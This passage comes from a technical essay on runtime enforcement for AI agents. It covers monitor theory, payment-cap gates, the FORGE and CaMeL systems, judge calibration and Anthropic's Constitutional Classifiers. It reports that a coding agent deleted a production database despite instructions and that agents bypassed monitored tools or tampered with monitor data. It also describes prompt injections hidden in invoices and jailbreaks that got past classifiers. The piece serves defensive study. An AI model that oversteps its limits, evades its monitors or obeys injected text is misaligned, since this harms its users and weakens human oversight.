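The bound also requires far more data than Wang and colleagues collected. For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, they calculate that the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving tasks require between 185 and 1,016, for a narrower form of the guarantee. They used 30 traces per task, so, as they acknowledge, the bound does not apply to their experiments, and the results are measured success rates.

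| Household agent | Runs with unsafe behaviour (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63 | 59.38 |
| Stops the agent below a 90% chance of staying safe | 2.60 | 10.42 |
| Stops the agent below a 50% chance | 21.35 | 41.14 |
| Adds a warning below a 90% chance | 14.07 | 47.74 |

Stopping the agent early prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most useful work. Warnings balanced safety and usefulness better, but the agent may ignore them because they are instructions in a prompt.

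In simulated driving, ProbGuard predicted every violation in advance. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its average warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to 0.01 seconds in another. A threshold of 50% gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but increased the false-alarm rate to 75%. At 70%, it raised an alarm on every safe drive.

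## Rule-based checks on an agent's actions

An action monitor compares each action an agent proposes with fixed rules and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. Unlike a shield, it doesn't plan ahead, so it needs no model of how the environment will respond, which makes it practical for an agent that deals with banks, inboxes and strangers. Many rules, such as spending caps and approval requirements, depend only on the proposed action and what the agent has already done.

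People often leave such rules to the prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. Baracaldo calls this kind of protection "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. The rule was precise enough to enforce with ordinary access control, and an agent without permission to delete the database could not have done so, regardless of the model's output.

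### Monitors that can only halt a program

The theory of what monitors can enforce is older than language models. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections belong to this class. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, because of three limits on what they can do:

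- A monitor observes a single run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself.
- It has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to prevent it, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

In one of Schneider's examples, the only action a seller may take after a customer pays is to deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking every other action, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops acting doesn't break the rule.

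A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either, including the one-hour deadline for a confirmation, because it can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. It could instead enforce a deadline of ten further actions by halting the assistant after the tenth.

The restriction to single runs limits what rule C can prevent. Rule C is a safety property when it is read as a ban on emails that contain personal data. But an email can reveal personal data without containing it. For example, the assistant might offer the plumber a Tuesday appointment if the neighbour is in hospital and a Wednesday appointment otherwise. Neither email mentions her, but a plumber who knows how the assistant chooses can work out whether she is in hospital. To detect this leak, a monitor would have to compare the email with the one the assistant would have sent if she had been at home.

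Schneider points out that information flow in this sense depends on other possible runs, so no monitor of this class can enforce exactly that rule. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after the program has read a file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

Several monitors of this kind can run together and enforce all of their rules, because blocking more actions never breaks a safety property. A developer can therefore write and test each one separately.

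### Buffering and inserting actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors, called edit automata, that can also hold actions back and insert new ones. An edit automaton must be sound (its output always complies) and transparent (a run that already complies keeps its meaning). They proved that, for runs that end, an edit automaton can enforce any property of single runs that a program can test. It holds back actions until the run so far complies, then releases them together. In their example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, the monitor holds back both the taking and the payment until the customer has attempted both.

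Some agents run indefinitely. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to runs that never end and shows that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless run complies exactly when it keeps returning to a point where the run so far complies. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".

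In theory, a monitor could hold back the plumber's payment until the assistant writes the confirmation, and then release both. This fails if the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, which exists only after the transfer. The assistant couldn't write the confirmation until the payment went through, so the monitor would never release either one. If the monitor released the payment first, it could no longer prevent a payment without a confirmation, because nobody can undo the transfer.

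The 2003 paper already covers programs that need the result of each action before they can continue. For these programs, the monitor has to pass on every permitted action immediately. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, when such a program may do anything in any order, an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, just like a monitor that halts the program. Ray reaches the same conclusion for monitors that check irreversible actions, using payments and confirmations as the counterexample.

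Buffering still helps with actions that the application can stage, such as edits to a draft or emails in an outbox. For payments, the developer can restrict the program instead. Ligatti and colleagues show that even a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce more properties if another mechanism guarantees that the program will finish what it starts. The developer could replace the payment tool with a single operation whose code makes the transfer and then emails a standard confirmation. The model could then no longer pay without a confirmation being sent, and the guarantee would depend on the application and the mail server instead of the model.

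### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray determines exactly which policies a monitor can enforce when actions are irreversible. The monitor is a gate that receives one proposed action at a time, together with the history of actions that took effect. It allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another before any action takes effect. It can also consult a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, which the theorem assumes are always right. The gate must be sound for every possible stream of proposals and must never alter a compliant stream.

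A gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate can recognise the policy's permitted prefixes. A permitted prefix is a partial run that can still be continued so that the whole run complies with the policy.

Half of the proof constructs a gate that enforces a given safety property by running a recogniser alongside the agent and refusing any action that would take the history outside the permitted prefixes. The other half shows that no gate can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. Such a policy forbids at least one run whose every beginning is also the beginning of a permitted run. The gate has to allow each action, because the run may still turn out to be a permitted one, so it lets the whole forbidden run through. A gate that substitutes actions or decides at random can't enforce any additional policies.

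### The daily cap, payment by payment

For rule B, the recogniser is a table of running totals, one for each pair of recipient and date. When the assistant proposes a payment of v, the gate looks up the total s for that recipient and date. If s + v is at most 500, the gate allows the payment and replaces s with s + v.

| Proposed payment | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
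|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 200 to the plumber | 0 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| Monday, 200 to the plumber | 200 | 400 | allow | 400 |
| Monday, 200 to the plumber | 400 | 600 | block | 400 |
| Monday, 100 to the plumber | 400 | 500 | allow | 500 |
| Monday, 300 to the electrician | 0 | 300 | allow | 300 |
| Tuesday, 100 to the plumber | 0 | 100 | allow | 100 |

The gate keeps a separate total for each date, so it never has to reset one. The date has to come from a trusted clock. If the model supplied it, a hidden instruction could make the model write tomorrow's date, and the total would start again from zero.

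A schema or validator also has to reject negative amounts, because a payment of −300 would make room for another 300. The gate has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two payments of 200 could both read a total of 200, both pass, and bring the real total to 600. If the bank rejects a transfer that the gate has already counted, the gate can leave the total unchanged. This may block a compliant payment later, but it won't allow a violation.

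### The fact that rule C needs

For rule C, the gate needs a judge to determine whether an email contains personal data. Ray's theorem would cover the rule if the judge were infallible. With a fallible judge, the gate still blocks every email to an outsider that the judge flags, but it enforces rule C only as well as the judge recognises personal data.

### Whether a rule set can ever block anything

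A developer who writes many rules may want a tool that checks them before deployment. One basic check is whether the rules can ever block anything, since a rule set that never does is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that they can increment, decrement and test for zero.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple program that stores two numbers and can increase, decrease and test them for zero. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever halt. Ray turns any machine into a rule set in which each action advances the machine by one step, and the rules forbid the action that would make it halt. The rule set can block something exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given rule set can block something could also tell whether any given machine halts,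 which is impossible.

The gate can still enforce the rules, because it only has to run the machine one step at a time. The impossibility applies only to predicting what the rules will do.

Caps, quotas and revocation avoid the problem. Ray describes a family of rules whose counters only go up. The rules compare each counter with fixed numbers, never with another counter, and a recipient's counter depends only on actions involving that recipient. The family includes rule B, "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access". Two simplifications make these rules possible to check:

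- Once a total passes 500, it can never come back down, so all higher totals are equivalent. In whole units, the checker needs only the values from 0 to 500 and one more for "over".
- The recipients' totals don't affect one another. If any payments can break the cap, payments to one recipient can, so the checker needs to examine only one.

The question then becomes a search through finitely many cases. The search needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, though it may take a long time in the worst case. Small changes can take a rule outside this family. For example, if refunds reduced the plumber's total, the counter could go down and Ray's method would no longer apply. A single counter that can go down isn't enough for the impossibility proof, but developers who want to check their rules automatically still have a good reason to leave refunds out of the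 total.

### Triggers, predicates and the order of calls

Current systems differ mainly in which facts their rules can use. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, some predicates and a response. For rule B, the trigger is a proposed transfer, the predicate is true if the day's total would exceed 500, and the response is to stop the action. A rule can also respond by asking the user, carrying out a different action or having the model reconsider.

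How a rule-based check responds to a violation affects the guarantee. Asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to the component that proposed the violation. Asking a person preserves soundness only if that person never approves a violation. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that reviewers with too many requests and too little time may approve them without real scrutiny. They recommend asking for approval selectively and showing the reviewer the relevant history.

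Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces constraints on the order of tool calls, such as a rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's account. It combines constrained generation with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Ray classifies Agent-C as a gate that can substitute one action for another. It can therefore enforce the same kinds of policy as a gate that only blocks, but it needs a safe action to substitute.

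### Rules about where information came from

An email to an outsider may be harmless if the assistant has read only public documents but dangerous if it has also read a medical file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor whose rules can take into account what the assistant has read. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph and connects each one to the later events that may depend on it. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a logical query language originally designed for databases.

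One of their rules blocks an action if it sends information outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data. In the email assistant, it could work as follows:

1. The assistant reads the plumber's invoice, which FORGE labels as untrusted.
2. A hidden instruction in the invoice leads the assistant to open the neighbour's medical file, which FORGE labels as sensitive.
3. The assistant proposes an email to an outside address.
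4. FORGE traces the email back through the graph, finds both labels and blocks it.

The labels spread to everything that depends on a labelled item, however many steps later. This rule doesn't depend on the email's wording, so an attacker can't evade it by having the model paraphrase or encode the medical details. For the same reason, it would block a harmless email that the assistant wrote after reading the two documents. The rule is a stricter substitute for the information-flow rule that Schneider showed monitors can't enforce exactly.

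False blocks are common with this method because FORGE cannot determine which parts of its context a model used. It therefore treats every message the model writes as dependent on everything in the context. This adds unnecessary connections to the graph, which can cause false blocks, but a missing connection could let a violation through.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions. An existing information-flow policy, from a system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the context contains untrusted text. It also blocks disclosures of confidential data to unauthorised recipients. Their own provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each set-up went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs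 five times. In the results below, every set-up also used a simple prompt-based defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
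| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the harmful call. Excluding attacks whose calls FORGE blocked completely, the success rates were 0.3% under the information-flow policy and 0.2% under the provenance policy.

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the information-flow policy also prevented most of the useful work. Under that policy, the email assistant couldn't pay the plumber after reading the invoice, even if the user had asked it to. The provenance policy allowed far more tasks, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than without a monitor. A developer who can tolerate a few successful attacks might prefer to select the tools in advance, which lowered the completion rate by only half as much as the provenance policy did.

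Speed was less of a problem. The average run took 7.7 seconds with the provenance policy and 5.9 seconds without a monitor. On a different benchmark, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

FORGE lets the agent read anything and checks what it does next. CaMeL, the system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), instead uses separate models to choose actions and to read untrusted text. The first reads the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. The second extracts information from sources such as invoices and web pages, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of every value and checks a policy before each tool call.

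For the plumber's invoice, the program might extract the amount and account number, make the payment and send the confirmation. An instruction hidden in the invoice to email the medical file can't add that step, because the planning model never reads the invoice. A hidden instruction could still cause the model that reads the invoice to return the wrong account number, so the policy has to restrict which sources an account number may come from.

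CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This seven-point loss is much smaller than FORGE's, but the two evaluations used different set-ups, so the figures don't show which method is better. Developers must build the agent around CaMeL, whereas FORGE can monitor an existing agent. CaMeL handles requests such as "do what this email asks" poorly, because the planning model can't read the text that determines the steps.

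### Conditions for the guarantee

A proof about a monitor applies to a real product only if four conditions hold:

- every action passes through the monitor, a requirement known as complete mediation;
- the agent can't alter the monitor, its rules or its records;
- the arguments, identities and other facts that the monitor uses are correct;
- the rule says what the developer meant.

Complete mediation is difficult for agents that can run code. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that bypasses the monitored email tool by writing its own function to send email. Schneider had earlier noted that a rule against sending messages works only if the developer has identified every way to send one. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and requests through two common web libraries, but not raw network connections. The developer can close that gap by running the agent's code in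 an environment with no network access except through the monitor.

Isolation has to cover the monitor's data as well as its code. If the assistant can edit the file that stores the running totals, it can reset the plumber's total to zero and pay another 500. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish external monitors from checks inside the agent's own program, which an agent that writes code might be able to bypass.

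The monitor and the tool must also interpret a call in the same way. If the amount is "1,000" and the monitor reads the comma as a decimal point while the bank reads it as a thousands separator, the monitor approves a payment of 1 and the bank sends 1,000. The monitor also can't treat the model's statements as reliable facts. The argument "approved: yes" shows only that the model wrote those words, so the approval should come from a record that only the approver can create. FORGE follows this principle for identities by verifying login credentials itself.

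FORGE can also decide on an action before it has all the relevant facts. It waits until its graph includes everything it has registered as a possible influence on that action. But if one tool starts several tasks at once, they can produce events that FORGE hasn't recorded yet, and the decision may miss an important connection.

A monitor enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Developers can have a language model translate a written policy into FORGE's rules, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation may leave out a condition or add one. They recommend checking that the rules cover every requirement and that every rule has a basis in the policy. Software can also search for contradictions and redundant rules. But neither check will reveal a requirement that the developer never thought to put in the policy, such as a limit on payments to new recipients.

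### Injected text and permitted actions

Hidden instructions can affect the model's proposals, but they can't create an exception to a deterministic rule. Suppose the plumber has already received 400 today and the next invoice includes a claim that an administrator has approved a higher limit. The model may treat this claim as true and propose another 200, but the monitor still blocks the payment. Rewording the claim can't change the result because the monitor doesn't use it in its calculation. A judge that reads the invoice is more vulnerable, as Ray's experiment with one added passage showed.

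The attacker can still misuse any action the rules permit. Rule B limits payments to each recipient, so an attacker with 20 accounts could collect 10,000 a day without breaking it. An additional cap of 1,000 on total payments would limit the loss to that amount. A list of approved recipients would prevent payments to the attacker's accounts, as long as the attacker couldn't add them to the list. A gate can enforce both the cap and the list exactly.

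Untrusted values are harder to check with rules. If an attacker changes the account number on a genuine invoice, the assistant may call the right tool with the right amount for a payment the user wants. A rule can catch the substitution only by comparing the number with a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the company's supplier records. A new supplier has no such record, so someone has to confirm the number another way, such as by phone.

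Attackers can also make the monitor block legitimate work. A hidden instruction to pay the plumber 500 would use up the daily cap, and the monitor would then refuse the payment the plumber is owed. With FORGE's information-flow policy, one untrusted email in the context can stop the assistant from taking any consequential action.

Some harm doesn't require a tool call. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, they didn't count blocked calls as successful attacks. The attacks that still succeeded affected the agent's final reply to the user, which the monitor didn't check. A hidden instruction could also make the email assistant tell its user that the plumber's invoice is paid when it isn't, and no rule about payments or recipients would detect the false statement.

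## Classifiers and judge models that screen outputs

For rule C, an action monitor uses a judge model to estimate whether an email contains personal data. The judge can detect a mention of the neighbour's operation in wording that no list of patterns would catch. But it also misses some violations and blocks some harmless emails, so any claim about the protection it provides has to be stated in terms of error rates.

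### How a judge scores text

A judge scores text, often from 0 to 1, and the surrounding software blocks anything at or above a threshold. The judge may be a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Ray, for example, asked models to rate each item from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly unsafe) and divided the answer by 100. The judge may also be a model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples). A third design is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes.

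For rule C, a judge could read the input, the output or the proposed action. An input check might catch a request for the neighbour's medical file before the assistant opens it, but it runs before there is an email to judge. An output check covers the draft email, and a check on the whole action also covers the recipient and any attachments. These matter because rule C can permit a sentence in an email to a colleague but forbid the same sentence in one to the plumber.

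The threshold determines which mistakes are more common. Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 emails to outsiders, 100 of which contain personal data, and the judge performs as follows.

| Threshold | Violations missed | Miss rate (%) | Compliant emails blocked | False-block rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1,980 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 99 | 1 |

Because violations are rare, most of the emails the judge blocks can be compliant even when its false-block rate is low. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 90 violations and 495 compliant emails, so about 85% of the blocked emails are compliant.

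### The error frontier

A better judge can lower both error rates at once, but the information it receives limits how far they can fall. Suppose that information sorts emails into just four kinds.

| Kind of email | Share of violations (%) | Share of compliant emails (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an illness or a card number | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Names someone other than the recipient | 30 | 10 | 3 |
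| Gives an address but no other name | 15 | 30 | 0.5 |
| None of these | 5 | 59 | 0.08 |

Each row's likelihood ratio is its share of violations divided by its share of compliant emails. The best rule blocks the kinds of email with the highest ratios first. Blocking only the top row misses 50% of violations and blocks 1% of compliant emails. Blocking the top two rows misses 20% and blocks 11%. To reach a miss rate of exactly 10%, the rule must also block two-thirds of the emails in the third row, chosen at random, which raises the false-block rate to 31%.

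No other rule does better with these four kinds of email, because blocking low-ratio emails in place of high-ratio ones always blocks more compliant emails for the same number of violations caught. Suppose a rule lets through enough emails from the second row to miss another 5% of violations. This spares about 1.7% of compliant emails, but to catch the same share of violations from the third row, the rule has to block another 10% of compliant emails.

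Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, to judges. For each miss rate, the lemma gives the lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs of rates form the error frontier. A different prompt, a second reading or a combination of judges cannot get below the frontier if it uses the same information. Most judges don't reach it because their scores don't rank emails exactly by likelihood ratio. Better training can bring a judge closer, but lowering the frontier requires new information.

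A judge that has read the earlier messages can tell that "she is home again on Tuesday", in an email to the plumber, means the neighbour is coming home from hospital. Without those messages, the sentence looks harmless. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, measured a similar effect in a chain of safety checks for small language models. The accuracy of the final check, which decides whether to release an answer, fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when it no longer received the evidence that earlier stages had collected.

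Extra information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction came from the trusted user in one case and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge that reads only the call cannot tell the two apart, so it would rank half the pairs correctly. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked 96.7% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model ranked 56.1% correctly, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

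### How well current judges separate violations

The area under a judge's curve of error rates, or AUC, is a common summary of its accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant item, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In July 2026, Ray had 23 judges score 132 items from AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, whose AUC was 0.813.

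These items were instructions without the surrounding conversation or tool call, so a judge with more context might do better. On a separate set of 60 curated tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge reached an AUC of 0.98 for Ray's version of rule C. That is encouraging, but the set covers several policies and so contains few examples of any one rule.

Developers should also test a judge on violations of their own rule, even if its maker sells it as a guardrail. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content, caught 85% of violations and blocked 9% of compliant calls in the curated set, but on AgentDojo it caught only 54% of violations and blocked 10% of compliant calls. An attacker's instruction to forward a file may contain nothing that a filter for hateful or violent text would detect.

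The AUC is also too coarse for choosing a judge. Three of Ray's judges had AUCs of about .81, but their error curves differed visibly at low false-block rates. A developer who can accept a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate has to check whether the judge can achieve both at once.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a judge's scores into the strongest statistical guarantee on offer. It works with any judge, makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and holds for a finite number of examples. For rule C, it has four steps:

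1. Collect n known violations, such as emails that leaked personal data.
2. Have the judge score each one.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the target miss rate d, and round down to get a whole number k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores.

With 39 leaked emails and a 5% target, k is 2, so the judge blocks everything that scores at least as high as the leak with the second-lowest score.

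The proof assumes only that the next violation is interchangeable with the collected ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The judge misses the violation only if its score is among the k lowest, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1). Step 3 ensures that this probability is no more than d.

If (n + 1)d is less than 1, k is zero and the procedure has to block everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 violations, a 1% target at least 99, and a 0.1% target at least 999. With 19 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest score in the set, so one unusually subtle leak can make the judge block almost everything. With 199 examples, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and a single odd case has much less effect.

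An assistant that takes several actions per task needs a lower risk target for each action. The probability that at least one of ten violations gets through is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, even if the errors are related. To keep the risk for a ten-step episode below 5%, a developer can allow 0.5% per step, which requires 199 known violations.

Ray shows that calibrating on whole episodes avoids this division. The developer records complete episodes, finds the lowest score given to a violation in each one, and calibrates on those scores. A 5% target then requires only 19 episodes, however many steps they have. But this method assumes that future episodes as a whole resemble the recorded ones, which is a stronger assumption than that individual violations resemble the recorded violations.

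### Finding violations that resemble future ones

When the assumption holds, the method is only slightly stricter than it needs to be. In Ray's simulation of 20-step episodes, it missed violations in 4.86% of episodes against a target of 5%. The main difficulty in practice is collecting suitable examples. If one email in a thousand leaks personal data, a developer has to check about 19,000 emails to find 19 leaks. Writing fake leaks is quicker, but they may be more obvious than real ones. The judge would then give them high scores, which would make the threshold too high and let subtle leaks through.

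A calibration set can also go out of date. Leaks from a plumbing company's inbox may not resemble those that occur once the assistant handles payroll. Changing the model that writes the emails, or the judge's prompt, can also shift the scores. One of Ray's weaker judges lost up to 0.15 AUC when only its prompt changed, although stronger judges varied by 0.03 or less.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false blocks. Ray calibrated four judges to the same 10% target on the curated tool calls and got very different results.

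| Size of judge (billion parameters) | AUC | Violations missed (%) | Compliant calls blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 6.9 | 58 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 32 | 0.998 | 3.8 | 4 |

All four met the target, but the smallest did so by blocking everything. On AgentDojo, all 23 judges blocked everything at a 5% target. At 10%, the procedure had just enough examples to use the lowest violation score as its threshold. With that threshold, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78.0% of compliant items. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the data were compatible with a miss rate as high as 26.4%. The poor results at strict targets are mostly due to the shortage of violations, so they don't show that these judges would be useless with a larger calibration set.

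### What happens after a block

Static tests treat each item separately, but an agent reacts when the judge blocks it. If the judge stops an email about the neighbour's operation, the assistant might leave out the medical details, give up on the task, or describe the operation more vaguely and try again. What it tries next depends on the judge's last decision, so a test on recorded emails cannot show how the two will behave together.

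Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes that included attacks, once with nothing checking its tool calls and once with each of two judges checking every call.

| Gate | Calls blocked (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.7 | 25.4 |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12 | 3.2 | 24.3 |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78 | 0.4 | 18.0 |

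The 3B judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but this judge still blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge had distinguished violations better in the curated test, but its effect on attacks across the benchmark was not statistically significant. Different thresholds explain part of this difference. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the static tests, didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried live.

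In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and five succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocks that led the agent to act differently afterward. Some may be due to chance, because even without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in one set of runs and 38 in the other.

The theoretical point doesn't depend on these counts. Ray compares two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. Half of their first proposals are violations, and their second proposals are always harmless. Because the judge gives every proposal the same score, a developer who wants zero risk has to block every first proposal. After a block, agent A proposes only harmless actions, but half of agent B's next proposals are violations, so the gate has to block B again. The gate blocks an average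 of 0.5 harmless actions per episode for A and 1.0 for B. This difference can't be detected from runs without a gate, no matter how many are collected.

A gate that stores its earlier decisions can use them as evidence about later proposals. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, an agent's second proposal was a violation 60% of the time after a high-scoring proposal had been blocked, compared with 2% after a low-scoring one, even though the second proposal always received the same score. With the risk limited to 5%, a gate with full memory blocked an average of 0.551 compliant proposals per episode, compared with 1.137 for a gate with a fixed threshold. For rule C, this suggests treating a rewritten version of a blocked email with more suspicion than the same text with no blocked email before it.

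### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly attacked classifiers in the published record are those that block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate example requests and answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The developers fine-tune classifiers on the results.

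The same method could work for rule C. The constitution for that rule might permit confirming an appointment with the recipient and forbid mentioning anyone else's health. Listing permitted content teaches the classifier what not to block.

The first system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the software stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. This approach lets a chat product display text as the model writes it, but the user has already seen everything before the stop. An email assistant can avoid this problem by waiting for the full draft before showing it.

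For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a domain. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours, and none got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One reported jailbreak appeared to succeed at first, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

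A later version was more practical. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and required 23.7% more computing. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack it for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. On the last two days, four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

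### Cheaper classifiers with more context

Attackers had exploited the separation between the two classifiers by making the model disguise its answers. An email about "the kitchen refit" looks harmless unless the judge has also read the message that made the phrase a code for the neighbour's operation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This extra information improves the trade-off between missing harmful answers and blocking harmless ones.

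To reduce computation, the final system first screens every exchange with a probe that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the software then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe. For an open model of moderate size, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

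The separate classifier checks only what the probe escalates, so the whole system misses every violation the probe misses. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low. This adds few false refusals, since a flag from the probe only triggers a check by the classifier. Training also averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one misleading word does not get a whole answer flagged.

| System | Computing overhead (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
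|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one high-risk vulnerability in its final system over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The paper puts the system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

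The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the first generation. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

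The size of the drop in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own first-generation system.

A refusal rate of 0.05% would be hard to match for rule C. A classifier can block all discussion of weapons chemistry without affecting many people, because few ordinary conversations come close to the subject. But an email assistant handles names, addresses and appointments all day, and many of its harmless emails closely resemble violations.

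### Safety margins in 2026

When harmless and harmful requests look alike, a classifier that blocks the harmful ones can also block harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold of its cybersecurity classifiers low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company made this safety margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it.

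Before the model launched in June 2026, an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, according to Bansal in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. Anthropic describes what the model did as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

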